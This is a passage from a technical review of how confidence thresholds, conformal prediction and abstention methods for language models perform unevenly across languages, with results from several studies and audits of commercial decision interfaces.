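These label counts assume that the calibration examples resemble the traffic. The random splits made sure of that, so the 90% results mostly confirm a theorem. Vangala and Navya also ran a harder test, in which they calibrated on the official development data and evaluated on the official test data. The news results did not change. On the tweets, overall coverage fell to 87.9% even with per-language thresholds, and three languages fell much further:

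- Moroccan Arabic, to 79.8%
- Algerian Arabic, to 84.8%
- Nigerian Pidgin, to 84.8%

Reshuffling the same tweets brought all three back to 90%. Chance can't explain the Moroccan result, because even a threshold set on only 200 tweets would have to be almost five standard deviations off. The development and test tweets must differ in some way that the experiment doesn't identify.

Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, found the same problem in a different task. He predicted human scores for machine translations in six language pairs, with a conformal interval around each prediction, and measured the average gap between the target and actual miss rates. Across the six pairs, the gap averaged 1.6 percentage points on reshuffled data and 3.2 on the official splits. For Sinhala to English, it rose from 1.3 to 4.0. In the Estonian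 data, the human scores had visibly different distributions in the training and test sets.

In both cases the two sets shared a dataset, language and task. A deployer who calibrates on a public benchmark and then serves real users should expect a larger difference. It is safer to label a random sample of the system's own traffic in each language. The sample has to include items the system would answer itself, because labels for items passed to people cover only the hard cases, and a threshold based on those alone would be needlessly strict.

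### Medical questions in Arabic and English

Mariya's study of medical exams calibrated two language models separately on English and Arabic questions. Coverage was on target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target level, and raw or temperature-scaled probabilities. Since the calibration and test questions were random parts of the same exam, this result too mainly confirms the theorem. Each figure also averages 100 splits, which hides some variation. She estimates that coverage for Qwen in Arabic at the 90% target could range from 86.7% to 92.5% on a single split.

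The models' low answer rates are the more informative result. The answer rate in the table is the share of prediction sets that contain exactly one option, based on temperature-scaled probabilities.

| | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English: options in the average set | 46% | 63% | 74% |
| Qwen, English: answer rate | 41% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen, Arabic: options in the average set | 63% | 78% | 88% |
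| Qwen, Arabic: answer rate | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Jais, Arabic: options in the average set | 77% | 89% | 95% |
| Jais, Arabic: answer rate | 3% | 0.2% | 0% |

Mariya calibrated on about 700 English and 1,230 Arabic questions, more than would be available in most low-resource languages. More labels would make the threshold more precise but would not shrink the sets, which are large because the models often fail to identify the correct answer. Loosening the target helps Qwen in Arabic a little and Jais hardly at all.

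Coverage also varied by subject within each language. At the 90% target, Qwen's coverage was 78% on 128 Arabic surgery questions, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce. Its lowest English coverage was 81%, in microbiology, but this figure is less certain because it comes from only 74 questions. Mariya calls these subject figures exploratory.

Mariya warns against reading the table as a comparison of languages, because the two exams are not translations of each other. Dental questions make up 30% of the English set, while anatomy is the largest subject in the Arabic one. About a fifth of the Arabic questions have five or six options, and all the English ones have four. The Arabic exam draws more on the earlier years of medical study, so harder material doesn't easily explain the models' lower accuracy on it. No fluent Arabic reader checked the questions. Mariya suggests running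 both models on an existing English machine translation of the Arabic exam, which would hold the content fixed.

A scoring program written for English can miss answers given in another script. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D. Counting only Latin letters captured 48% of its probability on average, and adding the Arabic letters raised this to 93%. Adding them changed the predicted answer on 35% of the questions but barely changed accuracy. Calibrating on Arabic questions gives valid coverage with either scoring method, provided the system scores new questions the same way, but a threshold calibrated on English would not have this guarantee.

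### Earlier evidence from translation quality

Three years before these experiments, Zerva and Martins (2023) found uneven coverage across languages and corrected it in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*. They studied a model that predicts the score a person would give a translation, in 16 language pairs. Because the output is a number, the conformal method returns an interval instead of a set of options. Such an interval could help to decide whether a translation is fit to publish or needs an editor.

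The study started with several existing methods for estimating uncertainty. Intervals meant to contain the human score 90% of the time contained it between 24% and 86% of the time, depending on the method. Adjusting the estimates to minimise expected calibration error brought this rate to between 66% and 69% for every method, which lowered it for the better methods. Conformal thresholds brought it to about 90% for every method.

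That was again an average over language pairs. Zerva and Martins then computed a threshold for each pair, a procedure they call equalised conformal prediction. These are some of the results, chosen to show the largest gaps:

| Translation direction | Uncertainty method | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, threshold per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto to English | Direct uncertainty prediction | 78.6% | 90.7% |
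| Tamil to English | Quantile regression | 79.3% | 88.4% |
| Chinese to English | Direct uncertainty prediction | 82.7% | 90.5% |
| Russian to English | Monte Carlo dropout | 82.8% | 89.6% |
| English to Japanese | Quantile regression | 99.0% | 90.9% |

Across all language pairs and methods, coverage ranged from 78.6% to 99.1% with one threshold and from 87.7% to 91.7% with a threshold per pair. The pairs with low coverage include some with Chinese and Russian, so scarce data can't be the only cause. For most methods, the direction of translation mattered more, and translations into English fared worse. With heteroscedastic regression, in which the model learns to predict its own error variance, a single threshold kept coverage between 86% and 94% for every pair. A better confidence score can therefore remove part of the unevenness without labels for each language.

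Zerva and Martins also tried to equalise coverage across good and bad translations. With one threshold, the intervals contained the human score for fewer than half of the worst translations. Setting a separate threshold for each quality level should fix this if the true levels are known, but for new translations they had to use predicted quality instead. Coverage for the worst translations improved but stayed far below 90%. Per-language thresholds can fail in the same way if the system has to predict the input language.

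### Identifying the language

A deployer can apply a pooled threshold without knowing an input's language, but a per-language threshold requires a program or the user to identify it. Suppose the deployer sets a Somali threshold on texts that people have confirmed to be Somali, and the identifier mistakes 20% of Somali articles for another language. If the threshold applied to those articles is as loose as the pooled one and covers 77.5% of them, coverage for Somali falls from 90% to 87.5%. In the worst case, none of the misidentified articles are covered, and coverage falls to 70%.

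The remedy is to run the identifier on the calibration examples too and group them by its output, so that the guarantee covers the texts it labels as Somali. Somali texts that it labels as another language still count towards that language's average, where a few misses may go unnoticed.

Language identifiers make more mistakes on ordinary text than you would expect from their published scores. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label the language of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight identifiers on it and on five older datasets. They used the F1 score, which is high only if an identifier finds most of a language's texts and rarely assigns other texts to that language. GlotLID, the best overall, scored 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on the web text, averaged over the languages it supports in each. No identifier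 scored above 75% on all six datasets.

Asking a language model to name the language is not a safe substitute for a dedicated identifier such as GlotLID. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8%, close to GlotLID's 93.5%, but on African languages it scored 66.6% while GlotLID scored 90.6%. Newer models may have closed some of this gap, but GPT-5 was weakest in the languages where a separate threshold matters most.

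Language identification is even harder on short, informal text. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) found that GlotLID's score fell from 93.3% on clean sentences to 71.8% on tweets, even though the tweets included none of the lowest-resource languages. AfriSenti consists entirely of tweets. Vangala and Navya acknowledge that their method relies on language identification, but they took each tweet's language from the dataset, so their experiment does not include language identification errors.

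Dialects are a further problem because people may not agree on which one a text is in. In *CommonLID*, people labelled some lines more than once, and 2,043 lines received exactly two different labels. For 1,218 of these, both labels were kinds of Arabic. Many of those pairs were just "Arabic" and "Modern Standard Arabic", but 283 were Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian. AfriSenti treats Moroccan and Algerian Arabic as separate languages, but a deployer who can't reliably tell them apart may do better to calibrate them together. The guarantee then covers the two combined, and one of them may fall below the target.

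Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Ojo and colleagues checked whether each identifier's two most probable languages matched the two in the sentence. The best result was a match in 16% of sentences, for Basque mixed with Spanish. For English mixed with Hindi, every identifier got both languages right in less than 1% of sentences.

Newer programs label each word instead and do much better. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the language of 93.2% of words and word pieces on average over 11 language pairs, compared with 71.6% for the next best program. Part of its training data came from the same collection as the test data. Most of the pairs combine European languages, and none includes an African one, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle Swahili mixed with English.

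Even if the system identified languages perfectly, it would still need a rule for choosing the threshold for a sentence that mixes them. It could use the strictest threshold among the languages present, as Barber and colleagues do for overlapping groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group guarantees to fractional membership in groups that the system can't observe directly. This might suit an identifier that assigns a tweet a 70% probability of being Moroccan Arabic and a 30% probability of being Algerian. Neither approach guarantees coverage for mixed sentences specifically, because a model may handle Swahili and English well separately and still misread a sentence that combines them. If one mixture is common in the traffic, the deployer can treat it as a separate language and label a few hundred examples.

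## Controlled experiments: using a stronger language to judge answers in a weaker one

If a model's confidence scores rank answers poorly in some language, a threshold for that language can keep errors low only by withholding most answers. Several research groups have tried to improve the confidence score by using languages the model handles well. The model can reason in English about a Swahili question, comment on its answer in other languages, or answer the same question in several languages for a program to compare. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations in one language can also score answers in another. It is simpler to translate the whole input into English before applying a threshold.

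### Reasoning in English

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine confidence measures on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, from high-resource to low-resource. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When they reasoned in English about questions in a low-resource language, the confidence measures improved substantially, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed.

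The researchers infer that the models largely understand low-resource languages and mainly have trouble generating text in them. This is plausible, because a model that couldn't understand the question would gain little from reasoning about it in English. But a model that only partly understood the question might still benefit, particularly if it had answer options to choose from.

Token probabilities worked best in smaller models, and the model's stated confidence worked best in larger ones. But Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so both measures are worth comparing on the model in question.

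*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide contrary evidence. It tested ten open models in six languages, separately varying the language of the question, the requested answer, and the instruction asking the model whether its answer was true. On exam questions, accuracy was 19.8 points higher for questions in English than for those in Hindi, while the requested answer language changed it by at most 2.6 points. This looks like a failure of comprehension, although the models had to give the option letter before explaining it, so the answer language couldn't affect any reasoning before the choice. Bad translations also explain part of the gap. Reviewers found major defects in as many as 10 of 24 Chinese or Hindi items, compared with 2 of 24 in English.

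A model told to use English may not do so. In the sample that Yeom and colleagues reviewed, models followed a request to answer in English only 34% of the time. A system that relies on English reasoning should therefore check which language the model used.

Changing the language of the judging instruction also changed average ECE by up to four points, even though the answers were identical. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. A threshold set with one instruction language therefore can't be reused with another. English wasn't always the best choice. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three question sets, and on two of them AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher when the instruction was in the language requested for the answer.

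Adding English text to the prompt has similarly mixed effects. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave models questions in the original language, in English, or in both. Giving Qwen3-4B both versions raised its accuracy on ten-option questions in Urdu and Yoruba from 28.6% to 44.6%, but also raised its ECE from 12.8% to 17.6%. On reading comprehension, English text alone improved both accuracy and ECE. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same test stayed at 44%. This is odd, because the model scored 82% on English versions of questions from high-resource languages, and the test is supposed to contain the same questions in every language.

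### A probe trained in one language

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on answers in a single language, marked right or wrong, and tested it on languages not in its training data. The probe averages the activations at one token across all layers, using learned weights, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds negligible computation per question.

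The experiments used open-ended questions in six languages from MKQA and Global-MMLU, with the answer options removed from Global-MMLU. GPT-4.1 models judged the answers. The main experiments train the probe on French, but the results from training it on English are more relevant here. Each table cell gives AUROC, then ECE, for the probe that reads the last token of the answer.

| Test language | Llama 3.1 8B, MKQA | Qwen3 8B, MKQA | Llama 3.1 8B, Global-MMLU | Qwen3 8B, Global-MMLU |
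|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78, 13% | 0.78, 13% | 0.77, 16% | 0.76, 19% |
| French | 0.76, 23% | 0.77, 14% | 0.74, 20% | 0.80, 18% |
| Spanish | 0.74, 20% | 0.79, 25% | 0.74, 15% | 0.77, 21% |
| Polish | 0.72, 41% | 0.74, 21% | 0.71, 14% | 0.76, 27% |
| Russian | 0.74, 52% | 0.70, 25% | 0.73, 11% | 0.77, 15% |
| Japanese | 0.64, 68% | 0.78, 20% | 0.71, 27% | 0.76, 22% |

The ranking transferred fairly well. The English probe's AUROC was at most 0.09 below that of a probe trained in the test language, except for Llama on Japanese MKQA questions, where it was 0.16 below. Across all language pairs, the drop in AUROC tended to grow with linguistic distance, but distance predicted individual cases poorly. On those Japanese questions, a French-trained probe did better than the English one for Llama (0.77) and much worse for Qwen (0.64).

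Calibration was far less dependable. Llama answered only 14% of the Japanese MKQA questions correctly, so with an ECE of 68%, the probe's average confidence was probably about 82%. A cut-off set on English would have released many of those answers. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate.

With Qwen on MKQA, a simpler score, the average probability of the answer's tokens, ranked answers about as well as the French-trained probe in Spanish and Russian, and better in Japanese. Its AUROC was 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, compared with 0.82, 0.80 and 0.64 for the probe. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 16% to 20% compared with 56% to 62% for the simpler score. A deployer who has labels for setting a threshold may therefore gain little from the probe.

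The useful information was mostly in the middle layers, which is broadly consistent with the layer ensembles of Zhou and colleagues. However, all six languages have plenty of text, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect worse transfer in languages with less.

### Feedback in related languages

Abstention methods developed for English do much worse in low-resource languages. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, measured gaps of up to 20.5% between high- and low-resource languages. One method asked the model for a confidence score, but in low-resource languages the model gave nearly every answer the same score, such as 0.8.

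Their alternative takes five model calls per question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes three paragraphs of feedback on its answer, each in a different language related to that of the question.
3. It reads the feedback and says whether the answer is true or false. The system abstains if the model says false.

They chose the languages using a database that compares languages by features such as grammar, sounds and geography. They scored the results by abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The table shows averages over seven low-resource languages of South Asia.

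| Language of the feedback | Aya-13B, exam questions | GPT-4, exam questions | Aya-13B, commonsense | GPT-4, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 55.1% | 61.3% | 50.1% | 47.8% |
| English | 59.9% | 61.7% | 52.7% | 42.1% |
| Three random languages | 58.3% | 63.1% | 55.1% | 45.7% |
| Three related languages | 63.5% | 67.8% | 57.7% | 59.2% |

Feedback in related languages worked best in every column, and feedback in English worked worst for GPT-4 on commonsense questions. The largest relative gain over an earlier method was 9.2%, or just under six percentage points. Feedback from a second model can also help. When GPT-4 answered the exam questions and Aya, a smaller multilingual model, wrote the feedback, abstain accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.5%.

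Abstain accuracy is an awkward measure for a deployer because it doesn't give the answer rate or the selective error. If a model is right on 40% of questions, a system that always abstains scores 60%, about as well as many of the systems in the table.

Feng and colleagues also considered making the abstention decision in English and copying it to other languages. In groups of three closely related languages, 74.5% of abstentions occurred in at least two of the languages. Among three low-resource languages, only 48.4% did, so a decision made in English is unlikely to suit Kannada or Nepali.

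### Voting on the feedback

Poor feedback can lead a model to reject a correct answer. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, tried to detect when the system should ignore feedback. The model judges its answer three times without feedback and three times with feedback in each of three related languages. The method measures how far the verdicts without feedback are from an even split, and how far the feedback shifts them. If the shift is larger in any language, the method takes a majority vote over all nine verdicts with feedback. Otherwise, it uses the verdicts without feedback.

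Across three models, two question sets and eight languages, this method beat the strongest alternative in four of six settings, by 3.5% on average. With GPT-4o on exam questions, its abstain accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 72.5% for Feng and colleagues' method. With ChatGPT on commonsense questions, an older method scored 59.5% and this one scored 58.3%.

The comparison of distances appears to be redundant. If the majority with feedback disagrees with the majority without it, the two sets of verdicts lie on opposite sides of an even split, so the shift between them must be larger than the distance to that split, and the method uses the feedback. If the majorities agree in every language, both votes lead to the same decision. The published rule is therefore equivalent to a majority vote over the nine verdicts with feedback. When that vote was tested on commonsense questions with Aya and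 ChatGPT, its abstain accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and language. The remaining differences may come from fresh samples. The gain over earlier work probably comes from voting instead of relying on one verdict.

The researchers count ten model calls per question for the full method, but they seem to leave out the three verdicts made without feedback. A version with feedback only in the question's own language takes four calls. Switching that feedback to English raised ChatGPT's abstain accuracy on commonsense questions from 50.8% to 58.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 74.9% to 72.3%. English feedback may be most useful for models that are weak in other languages.

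### Comparing answers from six languages

*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) looks for agreement between languages instead of asking for feedback. A translation program converts the question and its options into six other languages, the model answers each version, and the program translates the answers back. The system picks the answer most similar to the rest and abstains if the similarity is below a cut-off. This takes six model calls plus translation in both directions.

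Duwal tested five models on 200 exam questions in each of six languages. The best score was higher than that of the best model answering directly by 71.2% in Bengali, 20.1% in Swahili and 15.5% in English. It was lower by 11.6% in Japanese and 24.6% in Yoruba. Duwal suggests that poor translation caused the drop in Yoruba, where the translation program scores far lower than in Swahili.

The Bengali gain is hard to trust, partly because the two scores measure different things. The direct answers' score of 0.245 is plain accuracy, while the new method's 0.42 is the share of correct decisions, including correct abstentions, multiplied by the answer rate. On that second measure, abstaining at random on about a quarter of the questions would already raise 0.245 to 0.28. Some direct scores were also far below the 25% expected from guessing, such as 5.5% for the smallest model in Bengali, so the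 scoring program, which compared answers by similarity of meaning, probably missed some correct ones. Duwal also chose the cut-off on the same questions used to report the results, so it comes with no bound on later errors.

### Why a better score is not a guarantee

Even a score that works equally well in two languages can't make an English threshold safe in the other. Suppose that at some threshold the system accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones in both English and Amharic, but the model is less accurate in Amharic:

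| Out of 100 questions | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 50 |
| Correct answers accepted | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 15 |
| Selective error | 7.7% | 25% |

The AUROC can be identical in the two languages, yet the selective error is more than three times as high in Amharic. Closing the gap in uncertainty estimation, as Alfarano and colleagues did, therefore doesn't close the gap in errors unless accuracy is also equal.

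In this invented case, a deployer could work out the Amharic accuracy without labels, because the system accepts 60% of Amharic answers and only an accuracy of 50% would produce that rate. But this calculation assumes that the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are each the same in both languages, which only labels can confirm. The AUROC changes Kyriakou and colleagues measured show that the rates often differ.

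With exchangeable labels in the target language, a better score usually gives smaller prediction sets and a higher answer rate at the same error level. In the earlier Tamil example, a better score could recover roughly the eight points of answer rate lost to poorer ranking.

Feedback-based methods return only a yes or no. A deployer can test such a rule on labelled questions, but if it fails, there is no threshold to tighten. Counting the votes from nine verdicts instead gives a score from 0 to 9 that a conformal method can use. As with layer ensembles, the calibration labels must be separate from any used to choose the feedback languages or train a probe.

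### Questions that depend on local knowledge

Using English to judge answers is risky when the questions are about local law, history or customs. A model that reasons in English might give the American rule with high confidence when asked in Amharic about the legal driving age. Checking the answer in several languages may not help if the model learned the same foreign rule in all of them.

Terranova and colleagues found that models were better calibrated in English than in six other languages on multiple-choice questions, but they used only questions that annotators had marked as needing no cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. English helps less when questions do need such knowledge. In *MultiNRC* (2025), translating questions into English helped with mathematics but made a negligible difference on average in cultural reasoning.

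Yeom and colleagues wrote questions about the history, geography, society and celebrities associated with each of their six languages. Models were right 60.8% of the time when the question and answer were both in the associated language, and 48.5% when they were in two different languages, neither of them the associated one. After adjusting for how well models handle each language in general, using the associated language added 17 points for Korean topics and 19 for Hindi ones.

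The effect on confidence is less clear. Xue and colleagues found confidence most reliable in the language associated with the topic, but in Yeom and colleagues' experiment, AUROC was slightly higher when both question and answer were in another language. Feng and colleagues raised average abstain accuracy in low-resource languages from 44.3% to 53.2% by choosing feedback languages from the same cultural group.

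A calibration set translated from an English exam would contain few local questions, so it couldn't reveal the problem, but a sample of real traffic could. If local questions are common and the model often gets them wrong, they need their own threshold, and therefore their own labels.

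## Audits of commercial interfaces: one threshold for many languages

A team that builds on a commercial model usually can't retrain it or read its internal activations, but it can choose a confidence threshold. Vendors have offered models made for this purpose since September 2026. TypeSafe AI offered the first, Jev, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity soon followed.

Their products, known as typed decision interfaces, work like the open decision models that Du and colleagues tested. A developer sends a question with a fixed list of options and an input, such as a customer's message, and receives a probability for each option. "Typed" refers to the declared type of answer, such as yes/no or a choice from a list. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed set of options in training, but here the developer can supply new ones with every call. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, this works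 because the model scores all options with the same function and then rescales the scores to sum to one.

### The same request in 51 languages

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, published in October 2026, Junwei Yao and colleagues tested three of these interfaces: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. They used MASSIVE, a collection of short requests to a voice assistant, written in English and translated into 50 other languages. The model had to pick the user's intent from 59 options, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The question and the options stayed in English. Each interface received 1,000 requests in all 51 languages, with a threshold of 0.9.

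Given the same request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, gpt-6-luna chose the right intent in all three languages, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. The system would have answered the English speaker and sent the other two to a person.

A written plan, finished before the first of these requests, fixed the sample, the models, the threshold and one main measure. The main measure covers requests for which the model picks the right intent both in English and in another language. It is the share of those requests answered automatically in English minus the share answered automatically in the other language, averaged over the 50 languages. The plan also listed secondary measures, such as the answer rate and selective error in each language, but set no success criteria for them. The analyses of common error targets, certification, translation and other datasets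 were exploratory, so an isolated result among them deserves less weight.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead on requests correct in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Answer rate, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Answer rate, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Lowest answer rate | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
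| Selective error, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |
| Correct but withheld, English | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Correct but withheld, Swahili | 32% | 33% | 24% |

English led in all 150 combinations of interface and language. Its lead was about 2 points over Russian on every interface, but 37 points over Javanese on gpt-6-luna and 39 over Tamil on Microsoft's model. In a smaller exploratory sample, gpt-6-luna's answer rate was on average 7 to 8 points lower than in English for languages in the two best-resourced classes defined by Joshi and colleagues, and 17 to 22 points lower for those in the two least-resourced classes tested.

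The answers that users did receive were nearly as reliable as in English. On this task, the main effect of the model's weaker performance on speakers of other languages was that they had to wait for a person. The last two rows of the table show the share of requests that the system passed to a person even though the model had identified the right intent. This share is the model's accuracy minus the product of the answer rate and the proportion of released answers that were right. For Swahili on gpt-6-luna, it is 66% − 36% × 0.942, or about 32%.

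A large gap is avoidable. When the researchers ran the same requests through an older, smaller classifier fine-tuned on MASSIVE in every language, English led by only 1.8 points. That classifier answered 91% of the English requests, but it was less reliable, and in its worst language 13.9% of its answers were wrong.

#### Requests written in African languages

English has an advantage in MASSIVE because every other version is translated from the English one. The dataset has also been public since 2022, and its English sentences may be better represented in the models' training data. Yao and colleagues therefore turned to InjongoIntent, for which native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests themselves. The dataset includes human English translations of 622 of these requests.

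The interfaces still answered the English version more often. On requests they got right in both versions, English led by 28.5 points for gpt-6-luna, 33.4 for Microsoft's model and 25.0 for Perplexity's, so the English advantage can't come only from English being the original. The average leads on MASSIVE are smaller, but they include German, Japanese and other languages the models handle well, so the comparison doesn't show that native writing is harder than translated text. In Swahili, the lead on MASSIVE was already 22 to 30 points. With only 31 to 40 requests per language, the figures for individual African languages would be very uncertain.

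### Why calibration error can miss the gap

On gpt-6-luna, no language's ECE differed from the English figure by more than 1.8 points, although answer rates differed by up to 32. An invented case with 100 requests per language shows how this can happen:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with confidence 0.95 | 60, of which 57 right | 20, of which 19 right |
| Requests with confidence 0.70 | 40, of which 28 right | 80, of which 56 right |
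| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Selective error at a threshold of 0.9 | 5% | 5% |
| Answer rate at a threshold of 0.9 | 60% | 20% |

Confidence matches accuracy in every group, so ECE is zero in both languages, but the system answers three times as many requests in English. Equal accuracy wouldn't guarantee equal answer rates either. A model that gave all 100 requests a confidence of 0.85 and got 85 right would be as accurate and well calibrated as the English one, but the system would answer none of them because 0.85 is below the threshold.

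The example also shows that a lower answer rate doesn't necessarily mean the confidence scores are faulty. A model that understands Swahili less well should be less confident in it, even on the requests it gets right. To separate the effect of lower accuracy from faults in the scores, the plan called for recalculating each language's answer rate as if 75% of its answers were correct. English's answer rate was still 6.9 to 9.0 points above the average language's, so lower accuracy accounts for only part of the difference.

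An error limit can also fail when calibration error is small. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang tested Jev on MASSIVE in English and 51 other language versions. They used English requests to set a threshold meant to keep selective error at or below 5%. Jev's expected calibration error stayed between 0.9% and 3.0% in every version, but the limit held reliably in only 8 of the 51 non-English versions.

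Their questions had five options instead of 59, which made them much easier, so a threshold that let through more than 99% of the English requests met the limit. Of those answers, 96.2% were right, which put the error rate 1.2 points below the limit. Every version that lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy stayed within the limit, and every version that lost 1.2 or more exceeded it. With a lenient threshold like this one, a language's extra mistakes reach users, while the strict threshold of 0.9 in the other audit turned most of them into unanswered requests. An operator therefore has to monitor both the answer rate and selective error in each language.

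### The same error target in every language

The 0.9 threshold is arbitrary and might be too strict outside English. To check, Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, the lowest one with a selective error of at most 5% on a random half of the requests. They then measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The table compares the answer rate in English with the average over the other 50 languages.

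| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Threshold of 0.9, other languages | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| Own threshold for 5% error, English | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Own threshold for 5% error, other languages | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| English lead with own thresholds | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |

English's lead in answer rate grew. On the Microsoft and Perplexity models, English had made fewer errors than the target allowed, so its threshold could be lowered, and its answer rate rose by 6 to 9 points. The other languages gained only 1 or 2 points on average, and on gpt-6-luna they lost about 8. Many of the correct answers withheld at a threshold of 0.9 were therefore mixed with wrong ones at similar confidence, and the system couldn't have released them without exceeding 5% error. A deployer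 who lowers the threshold for Swahili just to raise its answer rate should expect more mistakes.

The researchers also gave gpt-6-luna a harder task, with 300 sentence pairs in each of the 15 languages of XNLI. At a threshold of 0.9, it answered 68% of the English pairs with a selective error of 11%, and 47% of the Urdu pairs with a selective error of 29%. No threshold brought observed selective error down to 5% in any language, including English.

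### Certifying a threshold with Learn-then-Test

The thresholds in the last table carry no guarantee. Their selective error averaged 5.1% to 5.2% on new requests, and it exceeded 5% in about half of the combinations of language and split.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The result is the same kind of guarantee on selective error as Geifman and El-Yaniv's. For a limit of 5% and a probability of 90%, the version used in the audit works like this:

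1. Fix a list of thresholds in advance, here 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.99.
2. Start with the strictest. Count the labelled requests that it answers, n, and the wrong answers among them, e.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were exactly 5%. If this is at most 0.10, the threshold passes.
4. Move to the next lower threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, answer nothing.

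If the model makes no errors, the probability in step 3 is 0.95 to the power n. It first drops below 0.10 at n = 45, where it is 0.0994, so the model must answer at least 45 labelled requests without an error. If it makes one error, it must answer at least 77.

The usual correction for testing 50 thresholds divides the 0.10 among them, which would raise the minimum from 45 error-free answers to 122. The fixed order makes this unnecessary. A threshold is bad if its true error is above 5%. All the thresholds tested before the first bad one are safe, so the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if that first bad one passes. The chance of that is at most 10%.

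However, the order of the thresholds has to suit the model. When the researchers added 1.00 to the top of the list, the procedure never certified a threshold for the Microsoft and Perplexity models. Those models never return a probability of exactly 1.00, so the first test had no answers to count and the procedure stopped. Brom and Weigang avoid this by skipping thresholds at which the model answers too few requests to pass the test even if every answer is correct.

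With the list ending at 0.99, the procedure certified a threshold in the following share of combinations of language and random split:

| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Languages in which a model has low confidence need the most labels, because only requests that the strictest threshold would answer count toward the 45. With 500 labels, Perplexity's model was certified in every split for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer.

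Certification therefore widens the gap in service between English and other languages. With 500 labels, and counting a failed certification as answering nothing, Perplexity's model answered 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in other languages. The figures were 74% and 45% for Microsoft's model, and 24% and 6% for gpt-6-luna, which had little margin because its selective error in English was already 5.1% at a threshold of 0.9. The guarantee also applies to each language separately, so in a system with 51 certified languages, about five could exceed the error limit by chance.

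Brom and Weigang's results suggest that the labels are still worth collecting. In 190 evaluations of Jev and an open model called Laya, mostly on MASSIVE, they compared Learn-then-Test with choosing the lowest threshold that seemed to meet the target. In 147 of the evaluations, the simpler rule exceeded its error limit in more than the permitted 5% of calibration draws, while Learn-then-Test did so in none.

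Those evaluations used calibration and test requests from the same pool. When tested on other MASSIVE requests, one version of Laya certified for 1% error exceeded that rate in 30% of draws. A 5% limit set for Jev on clean Portuguese or English text failed in 9 of 12 conditions with typing errors, under Learn-then-Test as well. These failures are another reason to label a random sample of real traffic, including misspelled requests.

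### Equal set coverage against equal answer rates

Conformal prediction can also treat languages alike, by giving each the same set coverage. Yao and colleagues applied Vangala and Navya's per-language thresholds to gpt-6-luna's answers, with 75 labelled requests per language and a 90% target. A pooled threshold had left set coverage below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages, but per-language thresholds brought every language to at least 91% on average.

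Under the one-option rule, though, the answer rates moved further apart:

| | Set coverage, pooled | One-option sets, pooled | Set coverage, own threshold | One-option sets, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 53% | 91% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 27% | 95% | 7% |
| Javanese | 86% | 22% | 96% | 5% |

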